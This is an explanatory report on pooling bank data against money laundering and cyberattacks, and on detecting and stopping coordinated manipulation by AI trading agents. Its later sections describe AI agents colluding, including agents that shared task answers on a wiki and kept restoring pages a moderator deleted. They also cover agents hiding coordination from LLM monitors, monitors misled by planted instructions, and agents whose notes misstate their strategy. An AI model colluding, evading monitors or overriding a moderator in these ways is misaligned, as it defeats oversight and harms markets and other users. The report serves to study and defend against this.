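
Each bank adds up the shares in its own column and announces the result. The three results are 48 + 73 + 91 = 212. Dropping the hundreds leaves a total of 12, so the banks open an investigation. Bank B has seen only one share of bank A's count, the 78. Without the other two shares, that 78 is equally consistent with any count from 0 to 99.

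The total still reveals some information. Bank A can work out that the other two banks have 9 alerts between them. If banks B and C share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from 12 and get bank A's 3. If the banks repeat the sum without bank C, the difference between the two totals is bank C's 4. The banks also had to name the company before counting, which told all three that someone was suspicious of it.

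The method also doesn't stop a bank from lying. If bank B enters 0, the total is 7 and the company escapes investigation, even though the arithmetic is correct. Cryptographic checks can prove that a bank followed the procedure, or that its number was within an allowed range, but someone has to audit the bank's records to find out whether the number was true.

The same splitting can hide each bank's update in federated learning, so the coordinator sees only the average. BIS suggests this to protect against leaks. But it would also hide bank C's −2.0, unless the banks had to prove that their updates were within an allowed range.

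Tracing payments through thousands of accounts takes far more computing than adding three numbers. BIS first tried to run all of Aurora's analysis on homomorphically encrypted data, but the encrypted records were too large to handle, even on a system with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. It instead encrypted only personal details, such as account identifiers, and added noise to the payment data. It did not test multi-party computation.

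### How much pooling helps in tests

For Aurora, BIS generated artificial payments between people, businesses and banks in several countries and hid money-laundering networks among them. It then compared how well different monitoring arrangements could find these networks. The arrangements in the last four rows of the table include the privacy protections.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false positives |
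|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Each bank alone, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| One pool per country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One pool across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, federated learning between them | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning only | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The cross-border pool found three times as many launderers as banks using rules alone, a result BIS emphasises, but much of that improvement comes from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing anything. Compared with banks already using machine learning, a national pool found perhaps ten percentage points more of the launderers, and the larger benefit was fewer false positives.

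Federated learning alone found more launderers than banks working separately, but it reduced false positives no more than machine learning inside each bank did. It also tended to miss the links between launderers, as expected, since it never joins up the payments. The privacy protections reduced accuracy only slightly. The best model found about 80% of launderers across borders without them and 75% with them.

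*Project Hertha*, a later BIS project with the Bank of England, is a better test of what sharing adds because it gave the banks and the payment system's operator equivalent machine-learning models. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight fictional banks and 308 million transactions. The researchers hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types in the transactions. Each bank knew a lot about its own customers. The operator saw payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of the payer and payee.

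Working alone, the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For types of scheme that the models had not seen in training, the share found rose from 33% to 41%. The scores helped most with schemes that spread over many accounts and banks, and least with those that mixed in cash or other kinds of payment. Banks that relied on the payment system's scores instead of their own did worse than before, so banks had to learn when to trust the payment system's scores.

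The models also needed confirmed past cases to learn from. A payment-system model trained on such cases found 39% of the illicit accounts, while one that looked for unusual behaviour found 6%, and more than nine in ten of the second model's alerts were false. An entirely new kind of AI-run scheme would probably be harder to detect at first, because there would be no confirmed cases of it. However, BIS found that a newer deep-learning model was considerably better at detecting unfamiliar schemes.

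Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 financial institutions using ten million artificial transactions. According to Swift (2025), a model trained by federated learning was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift's announcement doesn't give the detection rates or the number of false alarms, and doubling a detection rate of 5% would be much less useful than doubling one of 40%. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

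Synthetic data let researchers count the criminals a model missed, which is almost impossible in real life. But in Hertha, the researchers designed the laundering networks with advice from experts, so the results show how well models find the kinds of crime that experts already know about. Aurora assumed that criminals' habits stay the same. Real launderers would change their habits once banks pooled records, and might move their money through a bank or a country outside the pool.

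### Sharing about suspects, or about everyone

In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched a platform called COSMIC. Singapore's six major commercial banks can use it to warn each other about suspicious customers and ask each other questions. A bank may share a customer's details only when there are enough warning signs. COSMIC initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

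The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, found in *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) that the banks filed 461 additional reports of suspicious transactions in COSMIC's first year, involving S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion). They closed 1,152 accounts and put another 91 customers under closer monitoring. Sun (2026), in *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, reports that the platform also led to the detection of two suspicious networks.

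These figures show that banks acted on what they learned, but not how often they were right. A report records only a suspicion, and FATF does not say how many of the closed accounts belonged to criminals. FATF nevertheless recommended expanding the platform. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of risk within two years, according to Fintech News Singapore. Sharing was still voluntary when FATF reported.

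The United States has a looser arrangement. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. An institution first registers with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, and checks that the other has registered too. FinCEN clarified in 2020 guidance that institutions can share suspicions about the proceeds of fraud and other crimes without proof. If banks A and B were American, bank B could ask bank A whether its customer had really meant to send the £9,000, and bank A might discover the scam. But participation is voluntary, and somebody at bank B has to become suspicious first.

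Dutch banks tried to remove that limitation. In 2020, five of them, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their business customers' combined payments for patterns that no single bank could see. The records carried codes instead of names. The banks wanted a change in Dutch law to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis, but the national data-protection authority objected that it would amount to mass surveillance by banks.

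In 2024, the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that, from July 2027, will generally limit this kind of sharing to customers who already show signs of higher risk. After it was adopted, the Dutch banks decided to stop joint monitoring in its original form.

The EU's limit protects millions of people who aren't suspected of anything, but it also rules out the most valuable use of a pool, which is to find criminals nobody has suspected yet. In the £9,000 theft, the accounts at banks B and C might not look risky until someone links the payments.

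Singapore is now testing the broader approach that the Dutch banks gave up. In a trial that MAS announced in May, five banks are pooling transaction data to look for scams with AI models. Account numbers are hashed so that only the contributing bank can identify the accounts, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore deploys AI to combat financial scams*. Only authorised staff can use the data, under continuous monitoring, and they must delete it all when the trial ends.

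The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* reported in November that MAS will begin a design study in early 2027. The aim is an industry-wide scam-detection service, at first for accounts in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026). A permanent service would need stronger safeguards than the trial, because it could not protect customers by deleting all the data at the end.

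### Wrongful closures and slow answers

A false alert does more harm when banks share it. If one bank wrongly closes a customer's account, the customer can usually go to another. If that bank also warns five others, an innocent person or small business may be unable to get an account anywhere. Telling a suspect about an investigation can be a crime, so banks often can't explain their decisions, and the customer has no chance to correct the mistake.

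The number of mistakes depends on how many accounts a bank flags. In Hertha, when the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them, or 25, were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent. A flag at the first setting might justify freezing a payment while staff investigate, but a flag at the second could justify little more than a closer look.

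Shared systems can also reinforce their own errors. BIS proposes that banks tell the payment system what happened to each account it flagged, so that the model can learn from the outcome. If a bank closed an account only because of the model's score, then reported the closure as a confirmed case, the model would learn that its guess had been correct. Banks should report a case as confirmed only when they have independent evidence, and should send corrections to every bank that received the original warning.

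Banks also need to share warnings quickly. Staff who exchange questions about suspects on a platform such as COSMIC can expose a network and help prevent its next crime, but they will rarely recover money that moves on within ten minutes. To recover the £4,400 payments, bank C needs an automatic warning before it lets anyone withdraw them. Swift's trials included one such tool, which let banks check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time.

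A sensible rule is to let an automatic score delay a payment but not close an account. Bank C could hold the two payments for an hour while bank A phones its customer. If the alert is wrong, two people get their money an hour late. Before closing an account, a bank should have an employee examine the bank's own evidence and, where the law allows, ask the customer for an explanation.

### Warning other banks about an attack

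Warnings about cyberattacks raise fewer privacy problems, because they mostly describe the attacker. A bank can tell others which internet address an intruder used, what the malicious software looked like or which flaw let the intruder in, without naming any customers. Banks can act quickly on technical details such as addresses, but attackers can easily change them, so a description of the method is useful for longer. In South Korea, for example, a warning that intruders were entering through loan agents' websites could have helped other banks even after the attackers switched servers.

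The main network for such warnings is FS-ISAC, a non-profit organisation that the financial industry founded in 1999. Its members exchange details of threats and attacks, and colour labels show how widely a recipient may share each warning. Members can submit warnings anonymously, which makes it easier to admit to a break-in but harder for others to judge the source. A false warning could do damage, for example by leading hundreds of banks to block a supplier's address.

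Banks that join a network don't have to report everything they know, so the EU also requires reports by law. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it. A fuller report must follow within 72 hours of the first, and a final one about a month later. These reports go to authorities, not to other banks. DORA allows firms to exchange warnings with each other but doesn't require it.

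A four-hour reporting deadline may be too slow to help other victims, even though it is fast by regulatory standards. The four hours start only when the bank decides that an incident is major, which may itself take hours. If AI can turn a newly published patch into a working attack in less than a day, a warning that lawyers and managers hold for most of that day could arrive too late. Others may urgently need small clues long before the incident meets the legal definition of major.

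The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims when they share attack warnings, if they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November for less than three months. Companies could still share warnings during the gap, but with less legal protection. Short renewals make it harder to build automatic sharing systems, because a company's lawyers may want a person to review each warning whenever the protection lapses.

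In May 2026, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors committed to better information-sharing and to mapping the cyber risks that AI models create, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. This commitment does not itself create a working warning system. Singapore has gone further at home. In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced an industry taskforce on AI-driven threats, whose members had been meeting since May (MAS and ABS, 2026).

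### Why banks share too little

Legal protection alone may not be enough, because a bank that finds a flaw bears the cost while others get most of the benefit. Suppose 20 banks use the same payment software, and one could find a dangerous flaw by spending £500,000 on staff and AI. Fixing it would save each bank an expected £200,000 in losses, or £4 million in total. A bank that considers only its own losses would not search, because it would spend £500,000 to save £200,000. If all 20 split the bill, each would pay £25,000 to save £200,000.

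Aldasoro and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for coordinated searches for flaws and for more sharing of what they find. Banks also have little incentive to disclose a flaw or a break-in, because disclosure risks bad publicity and questions from regulators, and they can benefit from other banks' warnings without sharing their own. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore want sharing arrangements to be faster, more reciprocal and legally safer.

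The argument is strongest for software that many banks share, and weaker for a bank's own custom programs, where that bank gets most of the benefit of a repair. Banks also have selfish reasons to share, because they will need each other's help in the next attack and a break-in at one bank can frighten customers of all of them. FS-ISAC has lasted for more than 25 years largely on voluntary cooperation, so banks are willing to share, but they may share too little and too late.

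However, more sharing isn't always safer. If a bank tells thousands of firms about a flaw before a patch exists, the warning could reach an attacker who uses AI to exploit the flaw first. It is safer to tell the software's maker first, as is usual, then a small group of defenders, and then to give every bank the patch and the warning together. Small banks would hear last, so they would depend most on how quickly the maker and the defenders worked.

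## Can monitors tell coordinated AI agents from agents that react alike?

Suppose AI agents at 50 firms all sell the same share within a minute. Pooled trading records can show the pattern but rarely its cause. The firms may have received the same news or bought their agents from the same supplier, or someone may be directing the sales. Trading records can rule out some explanations. To distinguish among the rest, investigators usually need to know what each agent read and which model it ran on, or to rerun its decisions under changed conditions.

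### Four explanations for the same trades

Common news gives every agent a reason to trade, whatever software it uses. A common model makes agents interpret information alike, even when other models would disagree. In tacit collusion, agents have learned to compete less without any agreement. In a directed scheme, a person or an AI agent controls several accounts and gives each one a part to play. These explanations predict different things:

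| | Timing | Profits | If one trader breaks the pattern | After accounting for news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common news | Trades follow an announcement | Mixed, with early traders doing best | Others react only to the change in price | Most of the similarity disappears |
| Common model | Trades follow the same input, which may not be important news | Agents tend to gain and lose together | Others react only to the change in price | Some similarity remains among agents using that model |
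| Tacit collusion | Restraint lasts for many rounds, without trades having to coincide | All earn more than they would by competing | Others may punish it by competing harder | Unusually high profits remain |
| Directed scheme | Accounts act in a planned order, sometimes before the news | The group gains, though some accounts may lose | The controller changes or abandons the plan | Links between particular accounts remain |

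None of these predictions is certain. For example, in the noisy markets that Dou and his co-authors simulated, algorithms earned high profits because they had made the same mistake, and none of them punished a rival for trading more.

Both explanations can be true at once. If a forged headline makes 50 honest agents sell, they are reacting to the same news, but the headline is part of a scheme. An investigator would have to find out who published it and look for accounts that sold just before it appeared and bought afterwards.

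### Harm without a plot

Agents can do damage together without anyone planning it. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdrew was certain to get back 1, but the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it, so each withdrawal hurt the investors who stayed.

In one version, the fund's investments either doubled in value or became worthless. Suppose the chance of success is 80%. If nobody withdraws, staying is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. If the other 29 investors withdraw, the fund has to sell 29 × 1.25 = 36.25 of its 50 units of assets, which leaves 13.75 for 21 investors. Staying is then worth:

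0.8 × 2 × 13.75 / 21 ≈ 1.05

That is still more than 1, so an investor who cares only about the average return should stay whatever the others do. But investors run by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiments, withdrew together. They stopped withdrawing only when the chance of success reached roughly 85%. Each failure lowered an algorithm's estimate of what staying was worth. Once the estimate fell below 1, the algorithm rarely stayed again, so it got few new results that could correct the estimate.

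A monitor that checked for matching behaviour would have flagged these investors, while one that checked for suspicious profits would have found none, because withdrawing left the investors worse off. Neither check would have shown that the cause was the way the algorithms learned.

The risk of failure barely affected investors run by an LLM, DeepSeek's R1, who calculated the average return and acted on it. But when the best choice depended on what the others would do, 30 copies with identical prompts reasoned differently. Some expected the rest to stay invested and did the same, while others expected withdrawals or prepared for the worst.

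The researchers then gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects. In the case they examined closely, all 30 copies now reasoned the same way, but 14 stayed and 16 withdrew because their estimates differed. So agents that share a model and a way of reasoning may still act differently. R1 is far behind today's best models, and other LLMs might split differently or not at all.

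### What prices and profits can show

The easiest tests to run use records that regulators and exchanges already hold. Price and profit screens flag prices or profits that competition would not normally produce. A correlation screen estimates how each trader would normally respond to public information, subtracts that response and checks whether the traders' remaining movements match.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, used a correlation screen to look for signs that agents shared a model. They had 20 LLMs from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, running each model under three prompts. Bids by agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.110 when the screen accounted for two of the six features of each order, and 0.053 when it accounted for all six in more detail. About half of the apparent similarity had therefore come from agents reacting to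 the same public information. For agents on different models, the remaining correlation was almost zero.

Sharing a model therefore has a detectable but very small effect on agents' bids. A correlation of 0.053 means that one agent's unexplained bids account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. Xu and colleagues could detect this effect because they knew which agents shared a model and could average over 60 such pairs. A regulator without that information would have to find it in pairs of real traders, whose trades are often correlated for other reasons.

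Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions in which 39 bidders competed to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Many pairs of presumably honest bidders were so similar that, to keep false positives at 5%, a screen could flag only correlations above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. Collecting more data would not lower the threshold much, because it would measure the honest bidders' similarity more precisely without reducing it.

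When a screen examines one trader at a time, each trader's prices can look perfectly competitive even if they are linked to other traders' prices in a way that costs everyone else money. An investigator has to compare traders with each other to see the link.

Screens are more useful for choosing which cases to examine closely. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) uses high prices, price stability and how closely agents' bids move together to decide which of 18 simulated scenarios to test further. It favours stable scenarios in which an agent could gain by breaking away from the others. If an agent passes up such a gain, something may be holding it back.

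### Networks of agents that act together

In network analysis, each agent or account is a point, and a line connects any two that act at about the same time. Some lines will appear by chance, and an investigator can estimate how many by shuffling the names attached to the actions thousands of times and counting the lines in each shuffled version.

For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board. They shared answers to timed research tasks and restored pages that a volunteer moderator kept deleting. The Nightingale Collective investigated and made this public in September. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) then tested whether the timing of the edits alone could reveal the coordination.

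Murtuza's test for coordination would have given a positive result on any data. Murtuza counted pairs of edits that different agents had made to the same page within 24 hours. None of 2,000 shuffled versions contained more, which at first seemed to show coordination. But the analysis had removed every pair of edits by the same agent before the shuffling. All the remaining pairs counted as coordination, so no shuffled version could have scored higher.

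After the correction, the two edits came from different agents in 88.6% of the 27,162 pairs, which was less than chance would produce. The strongest pattern in the timing was single agents making several edits in a row. Yet 31.6% of all edits contained the language that agents used to relay information. A monitor that checked only timing would have mistaken agents that were openly working together for independent ones.

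A few busy pages could also distort the result. Adding eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, to the 2,647 others increased the number of pairs to 556,513. Heavily traded shares would have the same effect in a market, because thousands of unrelated accounts trade them every minute. Timing is likely to work better for spoofing than for looser cooperation, because in spoofing the false order and the profitable trade have to happen close together.

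### Replaying the market with one change

Economists usually distinguish a cartel from ordinary high prices by asking what would happen to a member that cheated. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a simulated market, including every agent's history and the random numbers it would use next. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, then compared its rival's behavior in the copy and the original.

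Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and one cuts its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 too, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. A rival that only maximised its current profit would also lower its price, by about 0.36 of the cut in one of the tests, so only a larger response is a sign of punishment.

Tran and Yu trained small LLMs against different rivals, then had each trained model play against a copy of itself. One model had learned against a rival that always copied the model's last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. Both pairs settled on nearly the same high price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so a price or profit screen could not have distinguished the two pairs.

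The replay could tell the two pairs apart. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither agent responded to a 10% cut by the other, so cheating would have been profitable. Each had learned to expect a punishment that the other would never carry out. In the pair trained against the undercutter, the rival matched the cut in full and the cheater lost money. This second result was fragile because it appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even then very small cuts were still profitable.

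Investigators could also remove the headline from the replay. If the 50 agents still sell, the headline wasn't the cause. If one firm's agent stops selling when it runs on a different model, the shared model probably matters. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) also suggests checking whether the pattern persists when the agents can exchange fewer messages. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of LLM agents, examines messages and actions together, along with what would have happened if some agents had acted differently.

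These tests provide the best evidence of cause, but they need working copies of the agents, and copies may behave inconsistently. When Tran and Yu ran models on their own servers, two identical copies gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls. For models they reached through OpenAI's interface, the figure was 23–45%, so they needed more trials to distinguish a real response from random variation. A test that cuts the price for one round may also fail to detect agents that punish only repeated cheating. Nobody can copy a real stock market, so regulators would have to test firms' agents in a simulated one. Reid and colleagues propose a shared testing environment for agents from different organisations, which would make this easier.

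### Reading the agents' internal states

Developers can record the intermediate results of an LLM's calculations as it writes. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in these results, such as those that appear when a model is lying. Earlier probes had separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that these probes had mostly detected something other than collusion.

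In Mohsin and Rahman's main test, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the worse option. The researchers also added agents that received the same instructions but refused. They measured the probe's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it always ranks a colluder above an innocent agent.

One published type of probe scored 0.46 at separating agents that colluded from agents that were asked to collude but refused, which is no better than guessing. Another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. These monitors detected that an agent had been asked to collude, whether or not it agreed. In finance, such a monitor would flag an honest trading agent for receiving an invitation to manipulate a share price, even if the agent rejected it.

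Mohsin and Rahman got better evidence by giving agents identical instructions and letting them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions from what the agents could see. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of innocent cases, the probe caught 45% of the attempts to collude. A monitor that tracked only the agents' public positions caught 5%, since in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued openly for the chosen option before the vote.

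The timing of detection also matters. A simple rule that looked at the votes identified collusion almost perfectly, but only after the vote. A market monitor that recognises manipulation from the collapse in price could help to convict the manipulator, but it would be too late to protect anyone who had already traded.

Probes also need access to the model's internal calculations. A firm can get this access for an open-weight model that it runs itself. For a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer would have to run the probe or give someone else access.

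### Shared logs and names for agents

Investigators can learn a lot from agents' logs, even without access to the models. If 50 agents sold because of a headline, each firm's log should contain that headline shortly before the sale. If one operator directed them, the logs may contain similar instructions or messages from the same source.

Reid and colleagues propose three measures to let investigators link logs from different firms. Every agent would have an identity that others could trace to a responsible organisation. Each organisation would digitally sign the record of what its agents did. The records would go into a shared, tamper-evident log. A signature stops a firm from later denying that it supplied a record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

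A monitor could then look across all the agents for prices that move together, bids that reinforce each other or matching changes in demand. Reid and colleagues want participation in the log to be mandatory, because firms may profit when their agents collude. A voluntary log would probably leave out the firms that investigators most need to see.

What agents write about their plans can mislead, as in Anthropic's hacking tests. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did match rivals' price cuts. Other models wrote about retaliation in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated, so an investigator who relied on their notes would have accused them of a strategy they didn't use.

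Idowu and colleagues reach similar conclusions by asking how methods used against human cartels could work on AI. Just as regulators require companies to keep records, firms would log agents' messages, actions and memory changes by default. Separate "overseer" agents with no stake in the trading would act as market surveillance teams. Audits would be partly random, so agents could not learn to behave well only when they expected a check.

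Some methods for detecting human collusion are harder to apply to AI agents. Many competition authorities let the first cartel member that confesses avoid a fine, and Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent that reports collusion. But an algorithm that has only learned to keep prices high may not have anything like knowledge of a conspiracy that it could report. Agents might also file false reports to harm competitors. Records of past misconduct are less useful too, because a firm can copy an agent, change it slightly and rename it.

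An identifier would therefore need to cover at least who operates the agent and which version of which model it runs on. Existing trading records sometimes contain a code for the algorithm, but not for the model behind it. Anand and colleagues urge regulators to collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how that AI was trained, which would also help fill the gap in researchers' data that Goldstein pointed out.

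With model identifiers, an investigator could compare agents that share a model with agents that don't. If 45 of the 50 sellers used one model, but only a tenth of all agents in the market did, the shared model would be a strong candidate to explain why they acted alike. It would be a weak candidate if the sellers used 20 different models in about the same proportions as the whole market.

Operator identifiers would let monitors count the independent traders in a market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. Four bidders with 25% each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one operator runs two of them, the figure becomes 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, which is 50% higher. In the Ethereum auctions, Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, which raised measured concentration by 247.5%.

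Owning several identities can be legal, so common ownership doesn't prove manipulation. But it is easier to establish than intent, and it shows which accounts a monitor shouldn't treat as independent. According to Aldridge, technical standards for identifying agents already exist. It will be harder to make firms use them and to check that the entries are true, since one operator can register many agents under different names.

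### Finding 100 schemes among a million groups

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alerts when coordination is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 groups of accounts, 100 of which are coordinated, and catches 90 of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of the innocent groups, the number of false alerts is:

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 would then be genuine. If each alert took four hours to examine, it would take about 22 people a year to examine them all. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce only about 100 false alerts. Almost half of the 190 alerts in total would then be genuine, and one person could examine them all in about five months.

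The example's proportion of coordinated groups is invented, since nobody knows the real one, but a million groups is realistic. About 1,400 accounts form almost a million pairs, and large brokers have millions of customers. In tests, current methods are also less accurate than the example assumes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe of agents' decisions in Mohsin and Rahman's main test would catch 45 of the 100 schemes, with the same 10,000 false alerts.

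A false-positive rate as low as 0.01% is difficult even to verify. To be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below that, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 innocent groups without a false positive. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark has fewer than 4,000 simulated episodes. They also found that a false-positive rate set on one group of prompts no longer held when the wording changed. Similarly, a rate measured in a calm market might not hold during a crash.

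One solution is to run a second test on the groups that the first one flagged. If the second test clears 99% of the innocent groups, about 100 false alerts remain. If it also recognises 90% of the coordinated groups, 81 of the original 100 remain flagged. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A profit warning could cause both a timing test and a correlation test to flag innocent accounts, because it makes them sell at the same time and in similar amounts. If the second test cleared only 80% of the innocent groups, 2,000 false alerts would remain.

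The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. A regulator could start with timing and profits, which are easy to check for every account, then examine ownership records and agents' logs for the groups that stand out, and use replays only for the few cases that are still unclear. This order also protects privacy, because investigators would read the detailed logs of far fewer innocent firms.

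### When the monitor is an AI too

No human team could read the logs of millions of agents, so an LLM would probably do much of the first reading. Agents may learn to hide their coordination from it, especially if their training rewards avoiding detection.

The monitor can also be misled directly. It reads text written by the agents it monitors, so it is exposed to hidden instructions just as a trading agent is. It may also accept an innocent-sounding explanation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did. A monitor that runs on the same model as the traders may also share their mistakes. If 50 agents sell a company's shares because of a forged bankruptcy report, the monitor may also treat the report as real and conclude that they had a good reason to sell.

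Some precautions would reduce these risks but not eliminate them. Ordinary software can count trades, compare times and check signatures, and persuasive text in a log won't change its results. The LLM can then explain or rank alerts, but should not be able to delete them. A second monitor built on a different model is less likely to make the same mistakes, though the same false information can still mislead both.

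People also need to check some of the cases that the monitor dismissed, because its alerts don't include the schemes it missed. Investigators can estimate how many it misses by planting simulated schemes in a copy of the records. If they plant 100 and the monitor finds 60, it misses about 40% of schemes like those. It may miss a larger share of new kinds of schemes that the investigators did not think to plant.

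## What can authorities do when they detect coordinated manipulation?

An exchange can cancel a trader's open orders within seconds. Recovering the profits takes much longer, and proving that the trader broke the law can take years. In the United States, proof is even harder when an algorithm learned on its own to manipulate the market, because most manipulation cases depend on what somebody intended.

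### From the alert to the courtroom

An alert about several accounts proves little by itself, so investigators must first preserve the evidence. Regulators usually tell the firms involved which records to keep, and destroying records to obstruct a US federal investigation is a crime. If an AI agent is still learning, its firm needs to save a copy immediately, because the agent may soon behave differently. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, calls for firms to document each retraining, each change to a model's objective and each staff intervention.

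Investigators then have to find out who controls the accounts. While they do so, others can already act:

| Action | Who can take it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one trader's open orders | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Seconds |
| Pause one US share | The exchange that lists it, automatically | After 15 seconds at a price limit |
| Pause all US shares | The exchanges, automatically | As soon as the S&P 500 falls 7% |
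| Suspend a US share for up to ten business days | The SEC | Hours or days |
| Hold a suspicious payment | The payer's bank | Seconds, if its software flags the payment |
| Freeze a suspect's assets | In the US, a court; in India, SEBI itself | Often days |
| Punish the manipulator | Regulators and courts | Usually years |

The people who can act fastest often see only part of the scheme. In the three-broker example, broker A could cancel the false bids at once, but they look harmless to it. A US regulator could see the whole scheme, but only on the sixth day, when the corrected, linked records are ready. At £2,400 a day, the trader would have made about £14,000 by then. The legal scholar Tom Lin makes a similar point about market turmoil, warning of AI-driven threats that are "too fast to stop", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*.

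The best chance to stop a suspicious payment comes before the money leaves. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they suspect fraud. An instant euro payment has to arrive within ten seconds, and after that the payer's bank can only ask for the money back.

In 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out nearly $1 billion belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. Five orders went through. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, where a bank became suspicious and the money came back. The other four sent $81 million to a bank in the Philippines. Bangladesh's request to stop those payments arrived on a public holiday, and when the bank reopened, it allowed most of the money to be withdrawn.

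Faster recalls work. In 2023, the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,008 cases with potential losses of $758 million, and the banks froze $538 million. But Americans reported $12.5 billion of losses from internet crime that year, so these cases were a small part of the problem. Whether stolen cryptocurrency can be frozen depends on the token. The companies behind the largest dollar-backed tokens can freeze them in a thief's wallet, but nobody can freeze bitcoin this way.

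### Stopping a market or a trader

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Individual shares also have price limits, which for most large companies are 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

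These rules respond only to prices, so nobody has to identify a culprit first, but they also miss most spoofing. The three-broker scheme moves a £10 share by 3p, or 0.3%, so it could run for years without triggering a pause.

Even a short trading pause can help when selling is automated. During the 2010 flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, though, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices shortly before.

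A kill switch stops one trader's activity without halting the whole market, and firms need one they can use under pressure. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix it by removing new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million.

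In June 2026, Breeden suggested exploring market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The law firm Burges Salmon overstated this as a need for kill switches. The Bank of England, the BIS and Germany's central bank are experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden suggested using such work to test possible remedies, such as building public-policy goals into agents' objectives.

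She did not describe how a market-wide switch would work. If it halted all trading, it would be a circuit breaker with a new trigger. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from AI, and current trading records don't show this. Even an honest label could be ambiguous when an AI only makes forecasts for a conventional algorithm. An AI-only switch might leave that algorithm trading on a faulty forecast.

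### What a halt can cost

Stopping a trader's orders doesn't close the trader's positions. Knight traded by accident for 45 minutes, and by the end it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

A kill switch can also create risk by stopping an algorithm before it completes a hedge. Suppose a market maker has bought £10 million of shares, and its algorithm is about to sell £10 million of index futures as protection against a fall. If a kill switch stops the algorithm before that sale and the market falls 3%, the firm loses £300,000 that the futures would have covered.

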